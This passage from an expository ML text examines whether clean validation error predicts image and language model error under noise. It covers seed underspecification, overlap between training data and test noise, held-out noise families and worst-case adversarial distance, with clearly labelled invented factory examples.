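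Gaussian noise, the simplest model of the factory's grain, showed one of the weakest relationships between error on clean data and error on corrupted data. Miller and colleagues present eight corruptions as especially clear examples of this relationship (fog, brightness, snow, frost, spatter, defocus blur, elastic distortion and saturation), none of which is random pixel noise.

### Why Gaussian noise broke the line

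Miller and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model. The right answer $y$ is $1$ or $-1$, and the inputs of each class follow a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how the inputs vary within a class. A linear classifier answers with the sign of $\theta^\top x$, where $\theta$ holds its weights. Assuming $\theta^\top \mu$ is positive, adding independent noise of variance $\tau^2$ to every input value changes its accuracy from

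$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top \mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top \Sigma\,\theta}}\right) \quad \text{to} \quad \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top \mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top \Sigma\,\theta + \tau^2\,\theta^\top\theta}}\right).$$

If the added noise has the same shape as the natural variation, meaning its covariance is a multiple of $\Sigma$, it shrinks the fraction by the same factor for every classifier, so all classifiers lie on one line. If the noise has a different shape, how much the fraction shrinks depends on which features a classifier uses.

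Two classifiers can have the same clean accuracy even if one uses a strong feature with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 and the other uses a faint feature with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1.

| | Strong feature | Faint feature |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Equal noise on both features (standard deviation 0.5) | 96.3% | 65.3% |
| Noise in proportion to each feature's own variation | 96.3% | 96.3% |

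As in the earlier two-feature example, clean accuracy does not show that the network relies on a faint feature. Here, whether that reliance increases error under noise depends on the shape of the noise.

Photographs vary much more in broad patterns of light and dark than in fine detail from pixel to pixel. Gaussian noise adds the same variance everywhere, so it mostly obscures the fine detail. When Miller and colleagues tested this explanation by adding noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, the $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This strongly supports the explanation, at least for these small images. Every corruption gave a straighter line on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, but Miller and colleagues leave the reason open. Clean error may therefore be a better guide for large photographs like the factory's, but this is a guess that needs to be tested by adding the grain to those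 photographs and counting the errors.

### Fifty networks that differ only in the random seed

Tuning usually ends with several networks of the same kind whose clean scores are almost equal. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this situation in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that have equally good held-out scores but may behave very differently on other data.

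Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how many days a person stays infectious. A model with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ fits any amount of early data as well as one with $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$, because both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second less than 5%.

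D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 image networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also tested BiT, a much larger network pretrained on 300 million other images. They fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times, varying the seed and how they initialized the new weights. The table gives the mean accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between networks in percentage points. All corruptions are at the highest severity.

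| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50s' accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on clean ones. If their scores followed a normal distribution, the best of the 50 would be right on about 25% of the pixelated images and the worst on about 14%. With 50,000 test images, sampling error on a single score is only about 0.2 percentage points, which is too small to explain this spread.

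Clean accuracy did not predict which networks would perform well on the corrupted images. For every corruption in the comparison, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation included zero. Scores under different corruptions were also only weakly related, so the network that performs best on pixelated images may not perform best on blurred ones.

With 50 networks, however, such an interval can include zero even if the true correlation is 0.4. Clean scores may have had slight predictive value that the experiment was too small to detect. On ObjectNet, the rank correlation with clean accuracy was 0.22 for ResNet-50 and 0.47 for BiT, and only the BiT correlation was clearly above zero.

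Larger models and more data did not remove the problem. BiT was much more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test and varied less under pixelation, but it varied more than twice as much under changed contrast. Part of this difference arises because ResNet-50's accuracy under changed contrast was only 9%, so it could not fall much further. On the $\Phi^{-1}$ scale, the spread for contrast is about 0.05 for both models. None of the corruptions in the table is random pixel noise, so the size of the seed effect under that noise could be quite different.

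D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They made ten versions that differed only in the random starting weights for the final stage of training, and tested them on images from four familiar types of camera and one new type. The versions' AUCs varied more on images from the new camera than on images from the familiar ones. There were only 287 images from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard test set, but the extra variation was still unlikely to be due to chance under a statistical test that allowed for the different sample sizes ($p = 0.007$).

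Calibration could differ too. Two of the ten versions had nearly identical reliability diagrams on the four familiar cameras but clearly different ones on the fifth. A hospital that checked calibration only on the familiar cameras would have had no reason to prefer either version, and might have bought the worse one for the fifth camera.

### How large a gap in clean error is worth trusting

These findings are compatible with the straight lines in the earlier studies. Suppose noisy error rises by one point for each point of clean error, and individual networks scatter around this line with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, like the ResNet-50s under pixelation. Clean and noisy error then have a correlation of 0.90 across networks whose clean errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, but 0.04 if that standard deviation is 0.1 points. The line is the same in both cases, but when the networks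 have nearly equal clean error, almost all the variation in their noisy error comes from the scatter.

Under the same assumptions, the network with the lower clean error also has the lower noisy error with probability $\Phi\bigl(g/(s\sqrt{2})\bigr)$, where $g$ is the gap in clean error and $s$ is the standard deviation of the scatter.

| Gap in clean error (points) | Scatter of 2.4 points, as for pixelation | Scatter of 0.3 points, as for brightness |
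|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 88% |
| 1 | 62% | 99% |
| 5 | 93% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

A validation set has to separate networks like those in the top rows. For pixelation, choosing between two networks by a 0.1-point gap in clean error is hardly better than choosing at random. The real chances of choosing correctly may be lower, because networks of different designs probably vary more than networks that differ only in the seed.

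The comparison in the table also depends on the gap being real. D'Amour and colleagues found that the differences between their networks on clean images were consistent with errors falling at random among the networks. Differences that are mostly due to chance cannot reliably predict error under noise, even if true clean accuracy does matter.

The factory's networks trained with light and medium noise also had nearly equal errors on clean data and very different errors under noise, but the developers had deliberately trained them differently. The seed experiments show that large differences in error under noise can arise even between networks that differ only in their random seed.

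### Where the line fails more badly

In some cases, even large differences in clean accuracy are a poor predictor of robustness. Miller and colleagues tested networks that detect tumours in tissue images, using images from a hospital that had supplied no training data and stained and scanned its samples differently. Networks with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on the new one. The variation remained after they averaged ten training runs for each design, so differences between random seeds do not explain all of it. Strong data augmentation reduced the variation but did not remove it.

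Extra training data can also move networks off the line. On wildlife photographs, networks first trained on ImageNet followed a different trend from those trained only on the wildlife images, so Miller and colleagues fitted a separate line to each group. On satellite photographs, both groups followed the same line. Developers now often start from a network already trained on a large dataset, so a line fitted to networks trained from scratch may not apply to theirs.

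Accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data can even be negatively correlated. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the right answer, can cause this. They proved for linear classifiers that under certain conditions on the noise and the nuisance features, the error on shifted data must be large. When the correlation is negative, choosing the model with the lowest clean error is worse than choosing one at random.

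Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, argue more generally that clean validation scores cannot identify the best network for shifted data without further assumptions, because networks with equal scores may rely on different features. To expose these differences, they train several networks together and penalize them for reacting to the same changes in an input. On a task that involved answering questions about images, this produced three networks that gave identical answers to most training and validation questions but relied on different parts of the image. Choosing among them still requires shifted validation data or knowledge of the task.

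This argument is sound, but it is only about what clean data can guarantee. In practice, clean scores have often predicted scores in fog and on rebuilt test sets, as the straight lines show. The factory cannot tell in advance whether clean scores will predict error under its own noise, because finding a reliable line requires testing many networks under that noise.

### Newer models and noisy text

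A 2026 test by Ferdous suggests that the problem persists in models that combine images and text. On clean food photographs, Qwen2-VL led SmolVLM by only two photographs out of 100, which could easily be chance. On very dark ones, SmolVLM led by 20 points, or about three standard errors. But this was the most extreme condition Ferdous tried, and two models cannot show how common such reversals are.

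*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) examines models that predict survival after treatment for prostate cancer. Doctors expect survival to fall, or at least not rise, as cancer stage increases, if everything else stays the same. Two models trained on the same data broke this rule in quite different ways. Vallon and colleagues then asked clinicians which inputs should push the prediction in only one direction, and built those requirements into training. The resulting model performed as well as before. This shows that developers can sometimes rule out bad behaviour without losing accuracy on ordinary test data, although the study did not test the models under noise.

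Language models are underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, a language model with 340 million weights, from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one 20 separate times with further seeds. On one task, working out which person a pronoun refers to, all 100 resulting models had an accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then tested the models on sentences where a model could take a shortcut by guessing from a person's profession and the pronoun's gender. The correlation between a model's gender associations and US employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Accuracy barely predicted how strongly a model relied on the shortcut, with a rank correlation of 0.08.

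Those sentences contained no typing errors, and BERT is tiny by current standards. Still, the result shows that models with equal scores on clean text can reach their answers in different ways, which noise in the text might affect differently.

A test with artificial errors may not show how well a model handles real ones. Taori and colleagues cite work by Belinkov and Bisk on language models, in which robustness to synthetic word changes carried over only to a limited extent to natural ones. For typed questions, developers should therefore test with real users' mistakes. For spoken questions, they should run real recordings through the product's speech recognizer.

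Suppose the factory also wants a language model to answer workers' spoken questions about its machines. It tries two models on 1,000 questions, first with correct transcripts and then with the recognizer's output. These results are invented:

| | Correct transcripts | Recognizer's output |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 92% | 80% |
| Model Y | 91% | 85% |
| Questions that only one model answers correctly | 100 | 200 |
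| Difference, Y minus X (points) | −1 ± 2.0 | 5 ± 2.8 |

The margins are 95% intervals from the paired calculation. Model X's lead on correct transcripts could be due to chance, but Model Y's lead on the recognizer's output probably isn't, so the factory should choose Y.

A company that rents a large language model cannot train it 50 times with different seeds to see how much its behaviour varies, so it should test the exact version it uses under noise. The supplier's next version may score better on clean data and still do worse on the recognizer's output.

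### Scoring several seeds under noise

Developers who train their own networks can find out how much the seed matters. The following procedure adapts the one that D'Amour and colleagues used:

1. Train at least five networks with identical settings and different seeds.
2. Compare their clean validation errors, and drop any network that is clearly worse than the rest.
3. Score the others on the same noisy copies of the validation set, separately for each kind of noise and each severity.
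4. Check whether the differences under noise are larger than chance would produce.
5. Choose a network by its noisy validation error, then score it on the clean and noisy test sets.

The factory might get these invented results for five networks trained with medium noise:

| Seed | Clean validation error | Noisy validation error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 11.6% |
| 3 | 4.1% | 7.4% |
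| 4 | 4.0% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 9.7% |

The factory would choose seed 2 based on clean error, but seed 2 has the highest error of the five under noise. Seed 3 makes ten more errors than seed 2 on the 5,000 clean photographs and 210 fewer on the noisy ones. If the two networks disagree on 12% of the noisy photographs, and the ten photographs of each part have the same correlation as before, the standard error of the 4.2-point difference is about 0.9 points. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in which parts were chosen.

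The average noisy error is 9.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points between seeds. These figures describe the training method, so the factory should use them to compare it with another method. With five seeds for each method and a similar spread, the averages would have to differ by about 2.3 points for the difference to be clearly more than chance. Comparing just one network from each method could easily favor the worse method.

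Five seeds give only a rough idea of the spread. If the results follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 1.0 to 4.6 points. Ten seeds with the same measured spread would narrow it to between 1.1 and 2.9 points. If repeating the full training that often takes too much compute, developers can repeat only the final stage, as D'Amour and colleagues did with BiT and the retinal network, but this leaves out any variation from the earlier stages.

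The factory chose seed 3 for its low validation error, so it should give the customer that network's error on the noisy test set instead of its validation error. The average over all five seeds would include four networks that the factory isn't shipping.

The factory also has to repeat the noise test whenever it retrains. If it trains a new network every month on the latest photographs, the error under noise can vary as it does between seeds, even with the same settings. It could rise from 7% to 12% while the clean error stays at 4%.

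## When the training data already contained the test noise

The factory chose the network with seed 3, which had been trained on photographs with added grain, and tested it on new photographs with the same kind of grain. No test part had appeared in the training data, so there was no leakage between splits, but training had exposed the network to this kind of noise many thousands of times. Its test error is a fair estimate for parts photographed with similar grain, but may be a poor guide to other disturbances, such as black and white specks from a faulty cable.

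### Training on one noise and testing on another

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each of several distortions, using photographs in 16 everyday classes such as dogs, cars and chairs. For comparison, people in a laboratory saw each distorted image for a fifth of a second. Each network was far more accurate than the people on the distortion it had been trained on, even though the test images were new.

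This advantage did not carry over to other distortions. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise changes every pixel by a random amount within fixed limits. The two look similar to a person, but a network trained on one did little better than guessing on the other.

Training on more kinds of distortion did not help much either. Two further networks were each trained on every distortion but one, and both reached high accuracy on the eight they had seen. On the omitted noise they scored only 11% to 14%, where guessing would give 6.25% and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%. Tests on only the eight familiar distortions would have made these networks look very robust.

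The test was harsh. Geirhos and colleagues trained with noise that was sometimes strong enough to replace 95% of the pixels, and they added the uniform noise to grey images whose contrast they had already reduced to 30%. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, used much weaker noise and got better results. They took a ResNet-50 that had already trained on ImageNet and trained it further, adding Gaussian noise to half of the images. These are its accuracies on ImageNet and ImageNet-C:

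| Further training | Clean images | All 15 corruptions | The 12 that are not noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise, one strength | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Gaussian noise, the five strengths in ImageNet-C | 76.1% | 49.2% | 45.2% |

Training on one noise raised accuracy on blur, weather and digital effects by 4.8 points, but the averages imply that accuracy on the three noise types rose more than six times as much, from about 27% to 59%. In the last row, where training used exactly the strengths in the test, accuracy on the noise types rose to about 65%, while the gain on the other corruptions shrank to 2.9 points. Rusak and colleagues chose the single strength by its results on ImageNet-C, so the other 12 corruptions were not strictly held out.

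An average over 12 corruptions can also hide losses. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that training on Gaussian noise made results significantly worse under severe fog and contrast changes. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) likewise found large gains on noise and losses on weather and digital effects. A plausible reason is that Gaussian noise mostly hides fine detail, so training on it makes a network rely on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog and low contrast weaken. This could matter to the factory because dim lamps also reduce contrast, so training on grain alone might help with grain but hurt with low contrast.

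The strength of the noise matters as well as the kind. Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, replaced a share of the pixels in MNIST digits with random values, in both the training and the test images. For each share in the test images, the most accurate small networks were those trained with about the same share. Each network still did best on clean images. A network that is more accurate than the others at its own training strength may therefore be less accurate than they are at another, so the factory should also test at strengths the network did not train on.

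### Why leaving out the exact test noise is not enough

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask developers not to train on the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, show that developers can obey this rule and still prepare a network for the test. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 images altered in various ways other than blurring, then tested them on motion blur. Networks trained on colour changes did no better than one trained on clean images. Networks trained on shifts and other geometric changes did much better, because the training images sometimes overlaid several shifted copies of a picture, which looks like blur.

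To measure this similarity, Mintun and colleagues pass images through a trained network before and after an alteration $t$. The average change in the network's internal features is $f(t)$. They then take many random samples $a$ of the training alterations and find the one closest to the average effect of the test corruption $c$:

$$d = \min_{a}\,\bigl\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \bigr\|.$$

They compare the test noise with the closest training sample, not the average one, because a network can learn from rare examples. If 98% of the training alterations are motion blur and 2% are impulse noise, the average alteration is very different from impulse noise, but the closest sample is almost identical to it. In their experiment with such mixtures, the error on impulse noise stayed low until impulse noise made up almost none of the training alterations.

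Mintun and colleagues calculated $d$ for all 512 combinations of nine common alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, a smaller distance clearly went with a lower error (a rank correlation above 0.6). Brightness was one of the exceptions. They then built a new benchmark from corruptions that were far from the old ones by this kind of measure. Training methods designed for robustness did significantly worse on it, although some still beat ordinary training. Part of their success on the old benchmark had therefore come from training on data that resembled the test.

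*The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) also suggests that a small share of corrupted training images provides most of the benefit. On CIFAR-10, the test loss fell sharply once 5% of the training images contained noise or blur, and it changed little beyond 10%.

### LAION-C and models trained on web images

Developers who train on 40,000 of their own photographs can check what kinds of noise they contain. Many image models now train on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, which nobody has looked through. If even one picture in a thousand were grainy, a collection of 400 million would contain 400,000 grainy ones.

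Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that ImageNet-C therefore no longer tests such models on anything new. They give three kinds of evidence, using LAION, a public collection of web images with captions:

- Searching LAION for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms easily turns up pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and compression.
- Scores on ImageNet-C have levelled off among recent models, while scores on Li and colleagues' new benchmark, LAION-C, still vary widely.
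- The features of LAION images are closer to those of ImageNet-C than to those of LAION-C, with distances of about 40 and 70.

The distance in the last item is the Fréchet inception distance. A network (here a version of CLIP) computes features for every image in two collections. If the features have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariances $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, the distance is

$$\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\bigl(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\bigr).$$

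This evidence is not conclusive, since recent models might do well on ImageNet-C because they have become more robust, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The Fréchet distance compares whole collections, so a distance of 70 is compatible with LAION containing a few pictures much like those in LAION-C. Mintun and colleagues' results suggest that a few similar training images may be enough to improve a model's score. Still, the search results alone show that training on LAION exposes a model to noise and blur.

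LAION-C has six distortions that Li and colleagues designed to be rare even on the web. A mosaic, for example, replaces each tile of the image with another picture of a similar colour, and "stickers" paste small patches of other pictures over it. Each distortion has five severities, and the task is again to pick one of 16 classes. Li and colleagues tested 58 image models and 19 students, who had 2.5 seconds to view each image. They also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024, on part of the data. The table gives accuracy averaged over the severities. For the models, it shows the highest score among those for which they list full results.

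| Distortion | ResNet-50 | Average person | Best person | Best listed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0% | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitches (shifted strips and colours) | 20.8% | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | 18.8% | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 23.4% | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 21.2% | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 7.0% | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

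The ResNet-50 had trained only on ImageNet. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best people, whereas in 2018 people were far ahead on distortions that were new to the networks. Averaged over all six distortions, the best single model scored 67.5%, the best people 55.2%, GPT-4o 54.1% and the average person 47.0%.

The claim that models match people is well supported, but the claim that models beat people rests on the last three rows. For one model, the paper's results by severity contradict its averages for geometric shapes and stickers, so those two rows deserve some caution. The models' lead on vertical lines could be chance, because each person saw only 600 images in total, and people still beat every model at the highest severity.

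Some of the models' success may also come from the background. At the highest severity, the stickers cover about 92% of the object on average, yet some models still gave the right class. Li and colleagues attribute this to background pixels that remained visible. A model that recognizes a boat by the water around it can identify the boat despite the stickers, but it would fail if the boat were on land.

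Li and colleagues repeated Geirhos and colleagues' result with a much larger network. They trained one of their models further on images with the LAION-C distortions, and its accuracy on new images rose from 51.2% to 93.6% for vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% for mosaics. The distorted images therefore still contain enough information to classify them. Training on these distortions would also easily make the benchmark useless as a test of new noise, and Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on them.

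LAION-C's distortions are artificial. One of them covers the photograph with stickers, which no camera does, so a bad score may not matter in practice. Taori and colleagues compared 204 networks and found only a weak relationship between robustness to artificial corruptions and robustness to newly collected photographs. LAION-C's severities are also partly arbitrary, because Li and colleagues adjusted them until either people or a particular model did no better than chance at the highest level.

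LAION-C has to use somewhat unnatural distortions to test these models on new noise, because any distortion that cameras commonly produce is almost certainly on the web already. Which test is better depends on what the developers want to know. The factory mainly wants to know its model's error under grain, so a realistic grain test is better for it. A model that learned to handle grain from web photographs is as useful there as one that handles it for some other reason. LAION-C is more relevant to how a model will behave when something unexpected happens, though it tests only six distortions.

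### Test questions and typing errors in web text

Language models raise the same problem. Web pages contain many typing errors, so a model trained on them has already been trained on misspelt text. A test with ordinary typing errors is still valid if users make the same mistakes. It is weaker evidence about how the model handles unusual errors, such as a speech recognizer's mistakes in transcribing the names of the factory's machines.

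The web also contains published test questions, often with their answers. A model that has memorized an answer may well recognize the question when it is misspelt, and this makes the model look robust. Suppose it has memorized a share $m$ of the old questions and answers those correctly with or without typing errors. On the remaining old questions it does as well as on new ones. If typing errors reduce its accuracy on new questions by $d$, they reduce its accuracy on old questions by only

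$$(1-m)\,d.$$

The factory could test for this by writing questions of its own and keeping them off the web. With $m = 50\%$, the invented results might be:

| Questions | Correct spelling | Typing errors | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, published | 92% | 87% | 5 |
| New, unpublished | 84% | 74% | 10 |

The old questions make the model look 8 points more accurate than it is and hide half of the effect of the typing errors. With 1,000 questions of each kind, the 8-point gap has a margin of error of about 2.8 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the new questions might be harder, as the new images were when researchers rebuilt the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. One check is to run an older model that finished training before anyone published the old questions. If that model also scores 8 points lower on the new questions, memorization is probably not the cause.

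Familiar data can also enter through a component that someone else trained. In *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict which of two chatbot answers a person had preferred. They trained it on comparisons about helpfulness and tested it on comparisons about harmlessness. Its inputs were the internal features of a larger language model, which had itself been trained on data from the same collection of comparisons. Hanselle and colleagues point out that the shift was new to the small network but not to the features it relied on. A factory that builds on a supplier's model could easily be in the same position without knowing it.

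### Keeping whole families of noise for the final test

The best remedy is to keep whole families of similar noise out of training and tuning and save them for the final test. Other families can be used for tuning. Hanselle and colleagues measured how well this works on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C, which has 19 corruption types in four families.

They trained networks with 32 combinations of five techniques. One adds Gaussian noise to the training images, another blends pairs of images, and a third trains on small changes chosen to do the most harm. They tried each combination at several strengths and then chose a network in three ways. The first used clean validation images. The second used corrupted images from three of the families, and the third used images from the remaining family, on which they also measured the final error. These are the errors at medium severity,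 averaged over three runs:

| Family in the final test | Chosen on clean images | Chosen on the other three families | Chosen on the same family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 44.7% | 21.5% | 14.0% |
| Blur | 23.2% | 14.1% | 13.8% |
| Weather | 14.2% | 11.9% | 10.8% |
| Digital effects | 14.0% | 11.9% | 10.0% |
| Average | 24.0% | 14.8% | 12.2% |

The average error was 25.1% with none of the five techniques, so choosing the network on clean images gained almost nothing. Choosing it on the other families achieved 78% of the improvement that came from choosing it on the final family itself. Calibration improved even more. When Hanselle and colleagues instead chose the network with the lowest calibration error, the average ECE on the final family was 11.0 points if they chose using clean images, 2.4 using the other families and 2.2 using the final family.

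Tuning on mild corruptions also helped with severe ones. At the highest severity, networks chosen at the lowest severity had an error of 27.5%, compared with 41.8% for networks chosen on clean images and 25.4% for those chosen at the highest severity.

The gains were uneven. In one of the three runs, tuning on the other families gave slightly worse results for weather and digital effects than tuning on clean images. Noise had the highest error in the middle column, and tuning on noise itself would have reduced that error by another 7.5 points. The factory should therefore still tune on the grain it expects.

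Even the 21.5% may be too low for new kinds of noise. Hanselle and colleagues did not use the noise family to choose their combinations of techniques, but one of the techniques adds Gaussian noise during training, and 22 of the 36 combinations they chose using other families included it. All 36 included training on the most harmful small changes. That training lowered the error on 15 corruption types but raised it by 6.2 points under changed contrast and by 2.6 points in fog. Results on these two corruptions had also become worse after Gaussian noise training in the 2019 study.

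The factory could proceed as follows:

1. List the noise that the network has met, including grain in the original photographs, noise that the developers added, and anything known about data from earlier training.
2. Group the kinds of noise by how they look and not by their names. Overlaid, shifted copies belong with blur.
3. Decide before training which families to use for training, which for tuning and which only for the final test.
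4. Report the error for each family together with how the developers used it.

The report might contain these invented results:

| Noise | Used in training | Used in tuning | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain | Yes | Yes | 8% |
| Compression | No | Yes | 11% |
| Blur | No | No | 19% |

A customer with grainy photographs can rely on the first row. Only the last row is evidence about noise the developers did not prepare for. If the developers change the network to improve the 19% result, blur becomes a tuning family, and they need a different family for the final test.

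Error on one held-out family of noise is weak evidence about error on the others. In Hanselle and colleagues' experiment, the errors on the four families ranged from 11.9% to 21.5%. Even if these families were a random sample of all possible noise, the 95% interval for the average error would extend about 7 percentage points either side of the average. Testing on more photographs would hardly narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only four families.

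Holding a family of noise such as blur out of training may leave the network much worse at handling it. Once the test is over, the factory can train a final network on all the families, including blur. The 19% then describes how well the factory's training method handles a family left out of training, and the factory needs to run a new test of the final network for every kind of noise it expects.

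If the model comes from a supplier, the factory may be unable to fill in the "used in training" column. It should ask the supplier and write "unknown" if there is no clear answer. Unpublished photographs from the factory's own line are new as images, but any model trained on data from the web has probably been trained on similar grain.

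## From average noise to the worst case

The noisy errors so far are averages over noise that nobody chose to be harmful. Someone who wants the network to fail can search for the one change that does the most damage. Suppose the factory pays a supplier for each accepted part, and the supplier can slightly alter the photographs. The factory then needs to know the worst-case error at radius $r$, which is the probability that some change of at most that size leads to a wrong answer:

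$$P\bigl(\text{there is a } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le r \text{ and } f(x+\delta) \neq y\bigr).$$

Here $\|\delta\|$ is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 could alter one value by the full 255 grey levels, or 1,000 values by about 8 grey levels each.

A low average error under random noise does not limit the worst-case error. Images that the network misclassifies can lie very close to a photograph, in a region so small that random noise almost never lands there. The two errors are still related, and for the simplest kind of network one determines the other.

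### The distance to a flat boundary

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues start with a network in which a flat boundary separates right answers from wrong ones. Let $d$ be the distance from a clean input to this boundary. Noise that runs parallel to the boundary has no effect, so only the part that points straight at it matters. If every pixel value receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, that part is also Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. The answer becomes wrong when it exceeds $d$, so the error rate $\mu$ on noisy copies of this input is

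$$\mu = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

At $\sigma = 0.1$, an error rate of 1% puts the boundary $0.1 \times 2.33 = 0.23$ away. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $n = 150{,}528$ values, so the typical length of the noise is $\sigma\sqrt{n} \approx 39$. The network gives the right answer after 99% of random changes of about this length, yet a change about 170 times shorter can make it wrong. Spread evenly over the image, this shorter change would alter each value by about 0.15 grey levels. Random noise rarely causes an error because it is spread over 150,528 directions, only one of which leads straight to the boundary.

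Lowering the noisy error moves the boundary away only slowly:

| Error rate at $\sigma = 0.1$ | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| One in a million | 0.48 |

The formula applies to one input at a time, so the factory cannot put its average noisy error into it. An average of 1% could mean that the network gets each photograph wrong in 1% of its noise draws, with the boundary 0.23 away from each one. It could also mean that the network always gets the same 1% of photographs wrong and the boundary is far from all the others.

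Real boundaries are curved, so only a high error rate under noise is conclusive. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to boundaries of any shape. If the error rate on noisy copies of an input is $\mu$, and $\mu$ is below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. At $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, this distance is again 0.23. The distance is measured from the noisy copies, so the clean photograph may be further from an error. No similar result guarantees a safe distance when the error rate under noise is low.

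### How well real networks match the estimate

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Some had ordinary training, some had trained on Gaussian noise, and one had adversarial training, which uses small changes chosen to do the most harm. For each test image, they found the noise strength at which the network misclassified 1% of its noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error by following the network's gradient, which measures how the output responds to each pixel.

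For most images, the nearest error Ford and colleagues found was close to the distance predicted for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted. They conclude that errors so close to clean images are unsurprising, given how often networks fail in noise.

The match was looser for individual images. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. Another search, which accepted any wrong class, found an error at 0.024. This does not contradict the formula, because the prediction used only the noisy copies that the network classified as a miniature poodle, but it shows how misleading an estimate from one kind of noisy error can be. For a CIFAR-10 image, the search found an error at 0.159. The paper gives a prediction of 0.081, but the 0.21% error rate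 it reports under noise implies about 0.11. In all these cases, the search may have missed closer errors.

Noise can also help to test defences against worst-case changes. Some defences only make the gradient vanish, so a search that follows the gradient misses errors that are still there. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences with this flaw, including JPEG compression and random resizing of the input. None of them improved accuracy under Gaussian noise, so a quick noise test would have given their developers a warning. Ford and colleagues advise scepticism about any defence that is said to give worst-case robustness but does not improve performance on corrupted images.

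Testing whether a defence improves accuracy in noise can lead to wrongly rejecting it. One adversarially trained MNIST network became more robust to small worst-case changes but no more accurate in noise. Passing the test is also weak evidence of worst-case robustness, because a network with a low error rate in noise can still misclassify inputs very close to the original.

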